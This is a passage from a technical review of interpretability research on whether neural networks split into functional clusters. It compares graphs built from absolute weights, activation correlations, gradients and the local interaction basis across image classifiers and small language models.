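The shuffle therefore controls for the distribution of weights in each layer and for the ease of cutting between layers. Another version shuffles only the non-zero weights among themselves, which also controls for the positions of the connections that survive pruning. The trained networks were still more clusterable than these shuffles, so clusterability depends on the sizes of the remaining weights as well as their positions.

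As Filan writes, modularity requires functional specialization as well as structural separation, and neither test shows that the clusters do anything.

The researchers also trained perceptrons on images of random pixels with random labels. When the networks could not learn the labels, their mean n-cut with 12 clusters was 9.34, compared with 9.33 for their shuffles, and none of the ten networks was significantly clusterable. In an easier version, where the networks could memorize every label, the mean n-cut was 8.75, compared with 9.15 for the shuffles. All ten of these networks were significantly clusterable, and about as clusterable as networks trained on real pictures. Clusters therefore seem to come from fitting the data and not just from running the training algorithm. But random labels contain no meaningful subtasks, so this amount of clustering cannot be evidence that a network has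 separated them.

If clusters followed subtasks, networks trained on tasks with separate parts should also be more clustered. Filan and colleagues tested this by giving convolutional networks two images at once, in separate input channels. In one dataset, both images belonged to the same class. In the other, they belonged to different classes, and the network had to output the last digit of the sum of the two class numbers. Networks trained on sums were somewhat more clusterable. However, Filan calls the results across all the datasets designed for this purpose ambiguous and says no simple theory predicts them.

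Clusters can also come from the starting weights. Before training, Filan and colleagues gave each hidden neuron one of ten random tags. They multiplied the weights between neurons with different tags by 0.6 and those between neurons with the same tag by 4.6, which keeps the average absolute weight the same. After training, these perceptrons were more clusterable, with no loss of test accuracy. A network may learn to use such random groups for different purposes, but one cannot tell from a low n-cut whether it has.

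Training directly for clusterability also helped little. Filan and colleagues added a penalty on three of the small eigenvalues that spectral clustering uses, which are low when a graph is easy to divide. In small pruned perceptrons, the mean n-cut fell from 7.11 to 5.51, and the number of networks with a lower n-cut than all their shuffles rose from four to seven out of ten. Test accuracy fell from 93.4 to 89.6 percent. Without pruning, the penalized networks had a mean n-cut of 8.93, higher than the 8.14 of their shuffles.

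### Testing clusters with lesions and visualizations

Hod and colleagues asked whether clusters are "locally specialized", meaning that each performs a comprehensible part of the overall task. They compared graphs whose edges were absolute weights with graphs whose edges were the squared rank correlations described earlier, measured on a validation set. They clustered each graph as a whole and also one layer at a time, together with the neighbouring layers. They used 16 clusters for small networks and 32 for those trained on ImageNet.

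A cluster can span several layers, so they divided each one by layer and tested the pieces, which they call subclusters. They compared each subcluster with 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer, using four measures:

- Importance is the drop in test accuracy after a lesion, which sets all weights into and out of the subcluster to zero.
- The class range is the accuracy drop on the worst-affected class minus the drop on the least-affected class. A high value means that the subcluster matters more for some classes than for others.
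- The visualization score comes from optimizing an image to excite the whole subcluster and recording the total absolute preactivation. A high score suggests that the neurons respond to related features.
- The output entropy measures how undecided the network is about the class of that optimized image. A low value suggests that the subcluster is tied to particular classes.

They treat the last three as measures of coherence, which is how consistently the neurons in a subcluster respond to the same features. To combine the results for a network with $n$ subclusters, they rank each subcluster against its 19 random groups, convert the rank to a percentile $p_i$ (low is good), and compute the Fisher statistic

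$$F = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_i .$$

Random groups would score 0.98 on average. A subcluster that does better than all 19 random groups has a percentile of 0.025 and contributes 3.69, while one that does worse than all of them contributes 0.03. A network with half its subclusters ranked first and half ranked last would therefore score 1.86. So a high Fisher statistic means unusually many subclusters do very well, even if the typical one does not.

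The tests used perceptrons and small convolutional networks trained on MNIST, VGG networks trained on CIFAR-10, and three public ImageNet networks, VGG-16, VGG-19 and ResNet-18. Each measure covered five of these six architectures. With two ways of clustering, this gives ten results for each kind of graph. The number that were significantly better than chance, after correcting for multiple tests, was as follows:

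| Measure | Weight graphs | Correlation graphs |
|---|---|---|
| Importance | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Visualization score | 7 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Class range | 2 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Output entropy | 1 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

Hod and colleagues found no clear difference between the two kinds of graph. This surprised them, since weight graphs contain no information about what happens when the network runs.

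The averages are less impressive than the counts. For each subcluster, they also computed $2x/(x+\mu)$, where $x$ is its score and $\mu$ is the mean score of its random groups, which equals 1 when the two are the same. Average importance was clearly above 1 in only three of the ten results for weight graphs and two of the ten for correlation graphs. In the CIFAR-10 networks, clustering the whole weight graph gave an average of 0.68, which corresponds to about half the damage of a random group. In VGG-16, the same method gave 1.21, or about 50 percent more damage than a random group.

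The class range is the measure closest to a test of capability, because it shows whether removing some neurons damages performance on one kind of input and spares others. The average subcluster scored below its random groups on this measure in all 20 results. This may be partly because removing a subcluster can't do very uneven damage if it does little damage overall. That does not explain VGG-16, where removing subclusters of all four kinds did more damage than removing random groups but spread it more evenly across classes. Recognizing a class may be the wrong subtask to look for, since neurons could instead specialize in shapes or textures that many classes share.

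There is some evidence of other kinds of specialization. Hod and colleagues trained perceptrons on images made of two half-width digits, with the last digit of their sum as the label. In both weight graphs and correlation graphs, almost all the first-layer clusters responded mainly to one half of the image, and they did so more than random groups of neurons. This is a modest success for the weights, because first-layer neurons connect directly to the pixels, so a neuron with large weights to pixels on the left will respond to the left.

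### How far the comparison supports weight edges

Correlation graphs don't measure influence, so these results do not show that absolute weights are as good as measured influence. The visualization score also seems to favour correlation graphs, since neurons that are active together on real images are probably easier to excite with a single image. In the CIFAR-10 networks, correlation graphs averaged 1.33 and 1.38 on this score, while weight graphs averaged 0.87 and 1.01.

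The importance test may favour weight graphs in a similar way. The random groups match each subcluster in size and layer, but not in the total weight attached to their neurons. If spectral clustering groups neurons with large weights, removing one of these groups could do more damage than removing a random group, whether or not its neurons contribute to the same subtask. Comparing subclusters with random groups of equal total weight would test this.

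Redundancy could also explain the results. Neurons that are near-copies of each other have similar weights and activations, so clustering either kind of graph will tend to group them. Such a group would be coherent without performing an interesting subtask. Hod and colleagues argue that redundancy is not the whole explanation. They trained CIFAR-10 networks without dropout or weight penalties, which should make them less redundant, and still found important subclusters.

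That argument is stronger for correlation graphs than for weight graphs. Without dropout and weight penalties, the Fisher statistics for importance rose from 1.40 to 1.48 and from 1.56 to 1.76 for the correlation graphs. For the weight graphs, they fell from 1.50 to 1.27 and from 1.15 to 0.94, and 0.94 is no better than chance. However, the average importance of the weight subclusters rose from 0.68 to 1.03 and from 0.81 to 0.99.

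The lesions also do not meet the tests of necessity and sufficiency described earlier. Each lesion removed only part of a cluster, from a single layer, rather than a whole cluster spanning several layers. None of the experiments kept a cluster and removed everything else. *Graphical Clusterability and Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (Casper, Hod and colleagues, 2022) describes image classifiers as "often highly clusterable and locally specialized". The evidence supports the weaker claim that clustering by weights finds more groups than expected whose removal hurts accuracy. Filan later said similarly that some of the groups, but not all, are important and coherent.

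### Similar inputs or similar effects

Even with data, there is more than one way to define an edge, because two neurons can be similar in what activates them or in how they affect the output. For example, two neurons might both respond to a loop at the top of a digit, but one raises the score for 8 and the other raises the score for 9. Edges based on what activates the neurons would group these two together, but edges based on their effect on the output would not.

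Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, compared these two ideas in more than 300 perceptrons trained on MNIST. They clustered the neurons within each hidden layer, so an edge in their graphs is a similarity between two neurons in the same layer and not a connection between layers. For neurons $i$ and $j$ with activations $a_i$ and $a_j$, they used four basic measures, where $\langle\cdot\rangle$ is an average over inputs $x$, $y$ is the vector of output logits and $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss:

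$$S^{\mathrm{cov}}_{ij} = \lvert \mathrm{Cov}(a_i, a_j) \rvert, \qquad S^{\mathrm{in}}_{ij} = \left\lvert \left\langle \frac{\partial a_i}{\partial x} \cdot \frac{\partial a_j}{\partial x} \right\rangle \right\rvert,$$

$$S^{\mathrm{out}}_{ij} = \left\lvert \left\langle \frac{\partial y}{\partial a_i} \cdot \frac{\partial y}{\partial a_j} \right\rangle \right\rvert, \qquad S^{\mathrm{hess}}_{ij} = \left\lvert \left\langle \frac{\partial^2 \mathcal{L}}{\partial a_i\, \partial a_j} \right\rangle \right\rvert .$$

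The covariance $S^{\mathrm{cov}}$ and the input sensitivity $S^{\mathrm{in}}$ are upstream measures, which depend on how the neurons respond to inputs. The output sensitivity $S^{\mathrm{out}}$ and the loss measure $S^{\mathrm{hess}}$ are downstream measures, which depend on how the neurons affect the output. $S^{\mathrm{hess}}$ is large when changing one neuron alters how much the loss depends on the other. Each measure also had a normalized version, for a total of eight. Lange and colleagues found clusters by maximizing a modularity score instead of minimizing the n-cut.

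The upstream measures mostly agreed with each other about which neurons belong together, and so did the downstream measures, but there was little agreement between the two families. The researchers had expected all eight measures to give consistent results. The same split appeared in wider and deeper networks. A graph can sometimes have several very different clusterings that score almost equally well, so the researchers also checked how well the clusters from one measure scored on the graph of another, and found the same pattern.

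Much of the agreement among downstream measures was already present in untrained networks, so it does not show that the networks had learned anything. Agreement among upstream measures appeared only with training. Training also brought the upstream and downstream measures slightly closer together, and Lange and colleagues think the two may agree better in larger networks with more structured tasks. MNIST may not have subtasks that a network would benefit from separating.

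The comparison with weights depends on which data-based definition is used, because different definitions produce different clusters. Hod and colleagues' correlation graphs are upstream, so the fact that they perform similarly to weight graphs provides little evidence about graphs built from effects on the output.

Lange and colleagues found that dropout greatly increased the modularity score, especially for upstream measures, but barely changed the number of clusters. They had predicted that dropout would make networks less clusterable, since it should encourage a network to spread each function over many neurons. To explain the increase, they propose that dropout turns groups of neurons into near-copies, so that when one is silenced, another can provide similar information. They suggest that this may also explain the effect of dropout in the weight graphs of Filan and colleagues. If so,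 some of the lowest n-cuts in those studies reflect duplicated neurons more than separate subtasks.

### Why the method does not carry over to transformers

Absolute weights remain in use for small networks. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025) uses them as edges for clustering, after rescaling each neuron's incoming weights to a norm of 1. This removes the effect of the target neuron's scale but not the source neuron's.

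All these weight graphs need a single number for each pair of connected units. A perceptron has one weight per pair, and a convolutional network has a small grid of weights that is easy to sum. Skip connections, which carry a layer's output past the next layers, complicate this somewhat. Hod and colleagues handled them in ResNet-18 by treating a unit that feeds several layers as a separate neuron for each of those layers. In a transformer, every later layer reads from the residual stream, so the same solution would require dozens of copies of each neuron in a deep model.

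MLP neurons in different layers also have no direct weight between them. Virtual weights can substitute for this weight, but for attention heads they are matrices instead of single numbers. How much one token's information affects another still depends on the attention pattern, which changes with every input.

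## The local interaction basis

In 2024, researchers at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, proposed a graph for transformers that replaces both the units and the edges. Each unit is a direction in a layer's activations (a fixed weighted combination of its neurons), and each edge is an integrated-gradient attribution averaged over a dataset. The method is designed to find directions such that few pairs in adjacent layers affect each other. Bushnaq and colleagues present the theory in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, and largely the same team tests the method in *The Local Interaction Basis*.

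### Parameters that do nothing on the data

A network is degenerate if many different settings of its parameters compute the same function. Some degeneracy comes from the architecture. For example, multiplying a head's value matrix by a nonzero constant and dividing its output matrix by the same constant leaves the function unchanged. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that trained networks have further degeneracy that depends on the data, and that this obscures the computation when one reads the raw weights.

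To measure the freedom, they adapt singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of models with redundant parameters. Let $V(\epsilon)$ be the volume of parameter settings with a loss below $\epsilon$. The learning coefficient and the effective parameter count are

$$\lambda(\epsilon) = \epsilon \frac{d}{d\epsilon} \log V(\epsilon), \qquad N_{\text{eff}}(\epsilon) = 2\lambda(\epsilon).$$

Suppose a network has 100 parameters and its loss is the sum of the squares of 30 of them. The other 70 don't affect the loss. The volume then grows as $\epsilon^{15}$, so $\lambda$ is 15 and the effective parameter count is 30. According to the theory, training favours solutions with a low learning coefficient, and these solutions also generalize better.

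Bushnaq and colleagues change the standard theory in two ways. First, they replace the average loss with a "behavioral loss", the mean squared difference between the outputs of the altered network and those of the original, because two networks can have the same average loss while computing different functions. Second, they keep $\epsilon$ positive, whereas the standard theory takes it to zero, because a network that has trained for a finite time implements an algorithm plus some noise. How to choose the value of $\epsilon$ is an open problem. One suggestion is to use the variation between networks trained from different random starting points.

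They identify three sources of freedom. The first two follow from the formula for the gradient of an output $f_k$ with respect to a weight,

$$\frac{\partial f_k}{\partial W_{ij}} = \frac{\partial f_k}{\partial p_i}\, a_j ,$$

where $a_j$ is the source's activation and $p_i$ is the target's preactivation.

The first source is linear dependence between activations. In the six-unit network, for example, $s_1$ and $c_1$ are equal on every input. Each such dependence leaves one free number for every unit in the next layer. Real activations are rarely exactly dependent, but a direction in which they vary little enough counts as free at a given $\epsilon$.

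The second source is linear dependence between gradients. If some combination of the next layer's preactivations never affects the output, the weights that affect only that combination are free to vary. This is less certain than the first case because the formula describes only small changes to the weights, and larger changes may still affect the loss.

The third source is ReLU neurons that fire on exactly the same inputs. One can therefore mix their incoming weights, using non-negative coefficients, and undo the mixing in their outgoing weights. A block of $n$ such neurons has up to $n^2$ free parameters, $n$ of which are the single-neuron rescalings described earlier. If all the neurons in a layer fire together, the weight matrices on either side of it act as a single matrix. Attention heads in the same layer have a similar freedom if their attention patterns always match.

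Bushnaq and colleagues prove that removing this freedom can make a graph sparser. In a ReLU perceptron, some choice of weights and coordinates removes at least one edge for every degree of freedom that comes from dependent activations or synchronized neurons. If one neuron's activation is a weighted sum of the others', one can shift its outgoing weights onto those neurons and disconnect it. However, the proof requires exact dependence, and the choice of which neuron to disconnect is often arbitrary.

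Weights with no effect on the training data may matter on other inputs. Bushnaq and colleagues reply to this objection that engineers often train networks with a penalty on squared weights. For any direction that never varies in training, the penalty pushes the outgoing weights towards zero, so the network learns to ignore that direction. Penalized networks should therefore also have less arbitrary weights. In the six-unit network, the smallest weights that give $t_2$ the same preactivations on both input types would replace the 3 and −5 from $s_1$ and $c_1$ with −1 and −1.

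### Why modular networks may have more freedom

The theory also gives a reason to expect clusters, which depends on whether a network's parameters can move along several free directions at once. If three parameters have the loss $w_1^2$, both $w_2$ and $w_3$ can take any value, and the settings with zero loss form a plane. If two parameters have the loss $w_1^2 w_2^2$, either can move away from zero, but not both. The settings with zero loss then form a cross, and the effective parameter count is 1 instead of 0.

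If two modules have no connections between them, changing the parameters of one can't affect which changes are free in the other, so the network has at least as much freedom as the two modules combined. But if a unit in the first module feeds the second, changing the first module's parameters may alter that unit's value and reduce the freedom in the second. Only changes that preserve the unit's value on every input are certain to stay free. Each connecting unit adds another constraint. Networks with fewer connections between modules should therefore have more freedom, and training should favour them.

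Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that this argument has gaps. It holds the weights between the modules fixed, and they don't know how much freedom comes from changing those weights, so a less modular network could have more freedom overall. Low-loss modular solutions may also be rare, or not exist for some tasks. They therefore claim only that modularity goes with more freedom if all else is equal. They say they know of no compelling reason why non-modular networks would have an advantage, but this is weak support without measurements. The predictions about training also apply directly only to networks at the lowest possible loss, which real networks rarely reach.

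### Why edge strengths should be logarithmic

The same argument suggests that weak connections constrain a unit less than strong ones. Suppose unit $i$ in one module connects to another module through a weight $w_i$ between 0 and 1. Disturbing the unit changes the loss by roughly $w_i^2$ times the square of the disturbance. To keep the loss below $\epsilon$, the mean squared disturbance must stay below about $\epsilon / w_i^2$. If $w_i$ is $\sqrt{\epsilon}$ or less, the connection effectively doesn't exist at that level of precision.

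If a connection of weight 1 removes $\tilde\gamma$ degrees of freedom, one of weight $w_i$ removes

$$\gamma_i = \tilde\gamma \left(1 - \frac{2\log w_i}{\log \epsilon}\right) = \tilde\gamma\, \frac{\log (w_i/\sqrt{\epsilon})}{\log (1/\sqrt{\epsilon})} .$$

For example, let $\epsilon$ be 0.0001, so that $\sqrt\epsilon$ is 0.01. A connection of weight 0.1 then removes half as many degrees of freedom as one of weight 1. Two connections of weight 0.1 therefore link the modules as strongly as one of weight 1, although their weights add up to only 0.2. The best division into modules minimizes the sum of $\log(w_i/\sqrt\epsilon)$ over the connections between them.

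The derivation assumes that the constraints are independent and that each would remove the same number of degrees of freedom at weight 1. Bushnaq and colleagues expect them to be independent only rarely, and describe the formula as a rough starting guess. The derivation also uses weights, whereas the experiments use integrated-gradient edges instead.

### How the method chooses directions

The method assumes that a layer has no more features than dimensions. The main alternative is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions and each feature is rarely active. Bushnaq and colleagues chose to test the simpler assumption.

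The calculation starts at the output and works backwards. In the final layer, it subtracts the mean activation and rotates the axes to align with the principal components, the uncorrelated directions that capture the most variance. In every earlier layer, it goes through the following steps:

1. Subtract the mean activation and find the principal components. Drop the directions with almost no variance and rescale the others so that each has a variance of 1. This rescaling is called whitening.
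2. For every input $x$, calculate the Jacobian $J_{ij}(x)$, which is the gradient of unit $i$ in the next layer with respect to direction $j$ in this layer. The next layer's units are the directions the method has already chosen there.
3. Combine the Jacobians for the whole dataset $\mathcal{D}$ into the matrix

$$M_{jj'} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|} \sum_{x \in \mathcal{D}} \sum_i J_{ij}(x)\, J_{ij'}(x) .$$

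4. Rotate the axes to align with the eigenvectors of $M$, which are the right singular vectors of all the Jacobians stacked into one tall matrix. Drop the directions with almost no effect on the next layer, and multiply the others by their singular values.

The first step removes the freedom that comes from dependent activations, and the last removes the freedom that comes from dependent gradients. Whitening is necessary because whitened activations stay uncorrelated when rotated, so the method can choose the rotation using only the gradients. Multiplying by the singular values makes a unit's size reflect how much it matters to the next layer rather than how much its activation varies.

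The full transformation of a layer's activations $a$ with mean $\bar a$ is

$$\hat a = \Lambda^{1/2}\, V D^{-1/2}\, U (a - \bar a) ,$$

where $U$ and $D$ contain the principal components and their variances, and $V$ and $\Lambda$ contain the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of $M$.

In a network without nonlinearities, each direction provably connects to exactly one direction in the next layer. There is no such proof for ordinary networks, where the choice of rotation is an informed guess.

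The method removes more than the freedom of scale described earlier. If no two eigenvalues are equal, it gives the same directions, up to sign, after any invertible linear change to a layer's coordinates and a matching change to the weights. But it doesn't remove the other freedom, which comes from neurons firing together.

The theory paper proposed using gradients of the network's final outputs, whereas the local version uses gradients of the next layer. The two versions gave similar results. In one small transformer, the original version needed 131 edges across the attention layer and 82 across the MLP to preserve accuracy, while the local version needed 133 and 82. Bushnaq and colleagues chose the local version because it needs less computation.

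The six-unit network also illustrates a drawback of choosing new units. It has only two types of input, so the mean-centered activations of its four sources lie on a single line, as do those of its two targets. The method would therefore give each layer just one unit, positive for one type and negative for the other. The result no longer depends on how one divides the weight between $s_1$ and $c_1$, but the detectors for type 1 and type 2 have merged. No clustering algorithm could then separate them, even though one can remove either detector from the original network and keep the other.

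### From attributions to clusters

With the directions in place, the edge from direction $j$ to direction $i$ in the next layer is the root mean square of the integrated-gradient attributions $A_{ij}(x)$. In a transformer, a unit also has a separate activation at every token position. If $t$ is the source's position, $s$ is the target's position and $T$ is the number of positions, the edge is

$$E_{ij} = \left( \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|\,T} \sum_{x \in \mathcal{D}} \sum_{s=1}^{T} \Big( \sum_{t=1}^{T} A_{is,jt}(x) \Big)^{2} \right)^{1/2} .$$

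The sum over source positions comes before the square, so positive and negative contributions can cancel across different earlier tokens but not across different target positions.

Calculating the gradient for every pair of positions would take a lot of compute. Bushnaq and colleagues instead give each target position a random sign, sum the signed outputs and differentiate the result. This estimate is correct on average, and they found that one random draw per sequence was usually enough. For GELU layers, they also replace the integral with activation times gradient, which is only an approximation there.

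For transformers, the method also treats the residual stream as part of every layer, so no edge skips a layer. LayerNorm divides the whole stream by a number that depends on all of it, which would connect every unit to every other. The method therefore gives that number its own unit in the graph.

Next, the researchers find out how many edges the network needs. They sort the edges by size and remove as many of the smallest as they can without performance falling below a chosen standard. The smallest edge that remains sets a threshold $\epsilon$, and the strength used for clustering is

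$$\mathcal{E}_{ij} = \log\left(E_{ij} / \epsilon\right) .$$

An edge at the threshold has a strength of zero. The logarithm reduces the differences between the other edges. An edge 1,000 times the threshold is 100 times as large as one 10 times the threshold, but its strength is only three times as great.

Ideally, Bushnaq and colleagues would divide the graph where the fewest units need to be removed to disconnect the parts. This is too expensive to compute, so they maximize a modularity score instead:

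$$Q = \frac{1}{2m} \sum_{l,i,j} \left( \mathcal{E}_{ij} - \frac{k_i k_j}{2m} \right) \delta(c_i, c_j) .$$

Here $l$ runs over pairs of adjacent layers, $k_i$ is the total strength of the edges between unit $i$ and the adjacent layer, and $m$ is the total strength of all edges. The factor $\delta(c_i, c_j)$ is 1 if the two units are in the same cluster and 0 otherwise. The term $k_i k_j / 2m$ is the edge strength expected between them by chance.

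The paper uses the Leiden algorithm to find clusters with a high score $Q$. The algorithm starts with every unit in its own cluster and moves units between clusters when this raises $Q$. It then merges the units in each cluster into a single node and repeats the process on the smaller graph. Unlike spectral clustering, it doesn't need the number of clusters in advance, but it has a resolution parameter that multiplies the expected strength $k_i k_j / 2m$. The default is 1, and lower values produce larger clusters.

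### Modular addition

The first test used small transformers that add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113. Researchers already understand how such networks tend to work. The networks turn the numbers $x$ and $y$ into waves of a few frequencies $k$ and combine them into terms such as $\cos(2\pi k(x+y-a)/113)$ for each possible answer $a$. Each term is highest at the correct answer, and using several frequencies makes that answer stand out more. Researchers can therefore check whether each unit represents a single frequency and whether each cluster contains the units for one frequency.

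Bushnaq and colleagues trained five networks from different random starting points. Each had one four-head attention layer and one MLP layer, and all five reached 100 percent accuracy. They compared against a graph that used principal components as its units.

The local interaction basis was better than the principal components at leaving out irrelevant directions. The researchers looked at the first 25 units between the attention layer and the MLP and counted those with incoming edges but no outgoing edges. Across the five networks, they found about 14 such units among the principal components and 3 in the local interaction basis. They counted by looking at the graphs and describe this as a rough measure. In the final layer, the principal components included many irrelevant directions and the local interaction basis had none. This second result is less impressive, since finding the principal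 components after the last linear step would also remove those directions.

Units in the local interaction basis were not clearly easier to interpret than principal components. The researchers took the ten most important units in each layer and counted those with more than 90 percent of their variance explained by a single wave. The two bases tied in three of the five networks. Principal components had more such units in one of the others, 16 to 14, and the local interaction basis had more in the last, 13 to 5.

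The results for edges were also mixed. The local interaction basis needed fewer edges across the attention layer to keep 99.9 percent accuracy in all five networks. Across the MLP it needed fewer in three networks and more in the other two.

Clustering separated the frequencies only some of the time. In the clearest example, the clusters mostly corresponded to the network's most important frequencies, 49, 38 and 36. But the researchers chose this network because it was the simplest of the five, and they lowered the resolution parameter from 1 to 0.5 to get this result. The clusters in the other networks were less clear, and the researchers concluded that the clustering algorithm did not reliably do what they wanted.

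Even a clean separation would be only partial evidence about capabilities. All the frequencies contribute to the same sum, so a cluster for one frequency carries out part of an algorithm rather than a separate task. Removing it might only make the network less confident in the correct answer.

### Animals and vehicles

The second test used perceptrons with two hidden layers of 60 neurons each, trained on CIFAR-10. The local interaction basis needed fewer edges than principal components in every layer of all five networks. About 25 edges between each pair of layers were enough to keep accuracy within 0.1 percentage points of the original. There are 3,600 possible edges between the two hidden layers.

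However, the low number of edges may partly reflect how little these networks use their nonlinearities, which would make them unusually easy to simplify. They classified only 46.6 to 48.4 percent of test images correctly, while a linear classifier on the pixels reaches about 41 percent. In a linear network with ten classes, the method would leave only about ten edges between each pair of layers.

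The units along one path of strong edges through the whole graph all distinguished animals from vehicles. Bushnaq and colleagues measured how well a unit does this with the AUROC, here the probability that a random image from one group scores higher than a random image from the other. The unit in the final layer had an AUROC of 0.932, almost as high as the 0.946 of the network's full output. Principal components spread the same distinction over several units.

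Whether an image showed an animal or a vehicle explained only 54 percent of this unit's variance. The rest could be noise, or the unit could have a second function. To test this, the researchers replaced the unit's value on each image with its average for the correct group. Accuracy rose from 47.6 to 54.6 percent.

The change gives the network information about the correct answer, so some improvement is unsurprising. But it also erases all other variation in the unit. If that variation served another purpose, losing it hurt performance less than the correction helped. The improvement is good evidence that the network uses the unit to tell animals from vehicles, and it is the closest either paper comes to linking part of the graph to a capability. However, the evidence covers only one direction in a layer, and the researchers found the path by looking for thick edges, not by clustering.

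### Language models

The method was much less successful on language models. Bushnaq and colleagues tested it on GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers and a residual stream of 768 dimensions, and TinyStories-1M, a much smaller model trained on simple children's stories.

In the middle of GPT-2 Small, a token's position in the text explained about 97 percent of the variance in the first four directions of the basis. One direction showed whether the token was the first, another grew steadily with position, and the other two oscillated. The principal components gave very similar results, so the extra rotation had not helped.

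Most of the other directions had no clear meaning. One was most active on the first token of surnames and brand names, but also on many other tokens. Another was most active on the word "Hawk" in the name of a graphics card, but that word did not explain the inputs where the direction was moderately active. The researchers also judged the directions less interpretable than features from sparse autoencoders, which learn a larger set of rarely active directions for a layer.

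In both bases, Bushnaq and colleagues could remove 80 to 95 percent of the edges across GPT-2 Small's attention and MLP layers before the loss rose by 0.1. The local interaction basis had only a slight advantage in some layers. An increase of 0.1 is fairly large, equivalent to about 10 percent higher perplexity. They describe this limit as arbitrary and don't claim that the lost performance is unimportant.

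These graphs are less sparse than the percentage suggests, because two layers of 768 units have about 590,000 possible edges between them, and removing 95 percent leaves almost 30,000. The edges across the attention and MLP layers were too dense to interpret, apart from a few strong connections from the position units. The researchers found no evidence of modularity in either language model.

The local interaction basis did somewhat better on TinyStories-1M, where it gave sparser edges than principal components did in every attention and MLP layer. This may be because the model is smaller, or because the researchers could calculate the basis directions from more data. They did not repeat the GPT-2 Small experiment with more data. They write that even if the share of removable edges rose from 80 to 90 percent, a detailed analysis of modules would still not be possible.

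"The Local Interaction Basis" suggests that the method may have failed because language models use superposition. If a layer has more features than dimensions, no set of perpendicular axes can give each feature its own unit. A unit will then mix several features and have edges to everything those features affect. This explanation is plausible, but the experiments did not test it.

Averaging over the whole dataset may also have contributed. An edge that matters for only one kind of text still appears in the averaged graph, so the graph can be dense even if the model uses few edges on any one input.

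### The missing comparison with absolute weights

Every graph in these experiments used integrated-gradient edges, whether its units were principal components or the new directions, so the comparisons test the choice of units. Because Bushnaq and colleagues never built a graph from absolute weights, their results do not show whether interaction-based edges are better than edges based on weight magnitude.

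The number of edges a network needs gives some indirect evidence that the largest edges include the important ones. The researchers removed the smallest edges first, and the 25 that remained were enough for the CIFAR-10 networks. But removing edges in order of absolute weight might have worked equally well.

There is a reason to think it could, at least in some layers. In a layer without a nonlinearity, the attribution from a source is its activation times the weight, so

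$$E_{ij} = \lvert W_{ij} \rvert \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\textstyle\sum_x a_j(x)^2} .$$

Whitened units have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so the square root equals 1 and the two kinds of edge are identical. The data still affect the edges through the choice of coordinates. In layers with a nonlinearity, the two kinds of edge can still differ, as they do in the six-unit network. A useful experiment would compare four graphs of the same network, with either neurons or the new directions as units and either absolute weights or attributions as edges.

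The experiments also never removed a whole cluster, or kept one cluster and removed the rest. It is therefore unknown whether any cluster is necessary or sufficient for what it appears to do, even in the modular addition network with the clearest clusters.

Four of the researchers later turned from activations to weights in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025), which splits a network's parameters into components that add up to the original weights. The interpretability company Goodfire has since extended this approach to full language models.

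## Weight-based and gradient-based clusters in the same networks

In *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability*, Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) clustered the same network layer in two ways, once from its weights and once from gradients collected during training. This clustering was a first step towards training networks to be more modular, the subject of most of the paper. The paper extends a shorter study, *Training Neural Networks for Modularity Aids Interpretability* (Golechha, Cope and Schoots, 2024), and a July 2025 revision changed one of its main conclusions.

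### Two similarity matrices for one layer

The clustering method adapts the spectral clustering of Filan and colleagues to a single layer. The layer is a bipartite graph, with its input neurons on one side, its output neurons on the other, and edges only between the two sides. Let $A$ be a matrix with a row for each input neuron, a column for each output neuron, and a similarity score in each entry. The method has three steps:

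1. Divide each entry by the square root of its row sum times its column sum.
2. Compute the leading $k$ singular vectors of the result, which give every input neuron and every output neuron a set of coordinates.
3. Run k-means on the input neurons and, separately, on the output neurons.

In the weight-based version, $A$ is the layer's weight matrix. In the gradient-based version, each entry of $A$ is an average cosine similarity between parameter gradients, on the idea that weights that update together probably belong to the same circuit. Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists of numbers are proportional and 0 when they are unrelated. The paper doesn't specify which gradients each entry compares.

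Comparing weights by their gradients is different from measuring how much one unit influences another. The gradient for a weight is the source's activation times the gradient for the target's preactivation. Two weights therefore have similar gradients if their sources are active on the same inputs and the loss pushes their targets in the same direction on those inputs. The size of the weight doesn't appear in this product, so even a weight of zero can have a large gradient, while a weight that the network relies on heavily may have almost no gradient because training has already brought it to a good value.

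In the six-unit network, for example, the weights of 3 and −5 have no gradient on either type of input. On type 1, the ReLU turns $t_2$ off, and on type 2, $s_1$ and $c_1$ are inactive. A gradient-based graph would therefore omit the weights that made the weight graph misleading, but it would also omit the inhibition that the network needs. Gradient-based clusters depend on data but are not clusters of interaction-based edges.

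### A score that depends on the weights

To compare the two sets of clusters, Golechha and colleagues define clusterability as the share of a layer's squared weight that lies inside clusters:

$$C = \frac{\sum_{i,j} W_{ij}^2\, \delta(c_i, c_j)}{\sum_{i,j} W_{ij}^2} .$$

As in the modularity score, $\delta$ selects the pairs in the same cluster. A layer with no weights between clusters has $C = 1$, and a random division into $k$ equal clusters has an expected $C$ of $1/k$. The 2024 study used the weights without squaring them, so positive and negative weights could cancel.

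$C$ is a weight-magnitude score, so it cannot show which clusters correspond to the network's functions. In the six-unit network, the clusters from absolute weights have a $C$ of 0.97, but removing either one destroys both capabilities. The split into $\{s_1, c_1, t_1\}$ and $\{s_2, c_2, t_2\}$, which separates the capabilities, has a $C$ of 0.03.

$C$ describes activity only when the layer's inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance. It is then the share of the variance in the output neurons' preactivations that comes from their own clusters. Real neurons' activations rarely meet these conditions.

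In a network trained on CIFAR-10, $C$ was about 0.6 with two clusters, compared with 0.5 by chance. If the clusters are equal in size, a typical weight inside a cluster is only about 22 percent larger than one between clusters. Unequal clusters could produce the same score even if every weight had the same size, for example if one cluster contained 72 percent of the neurons on each side and the other contained 28 percent. Golechha and colleagues conclude that the clusters interfere with each other too much to study separately.

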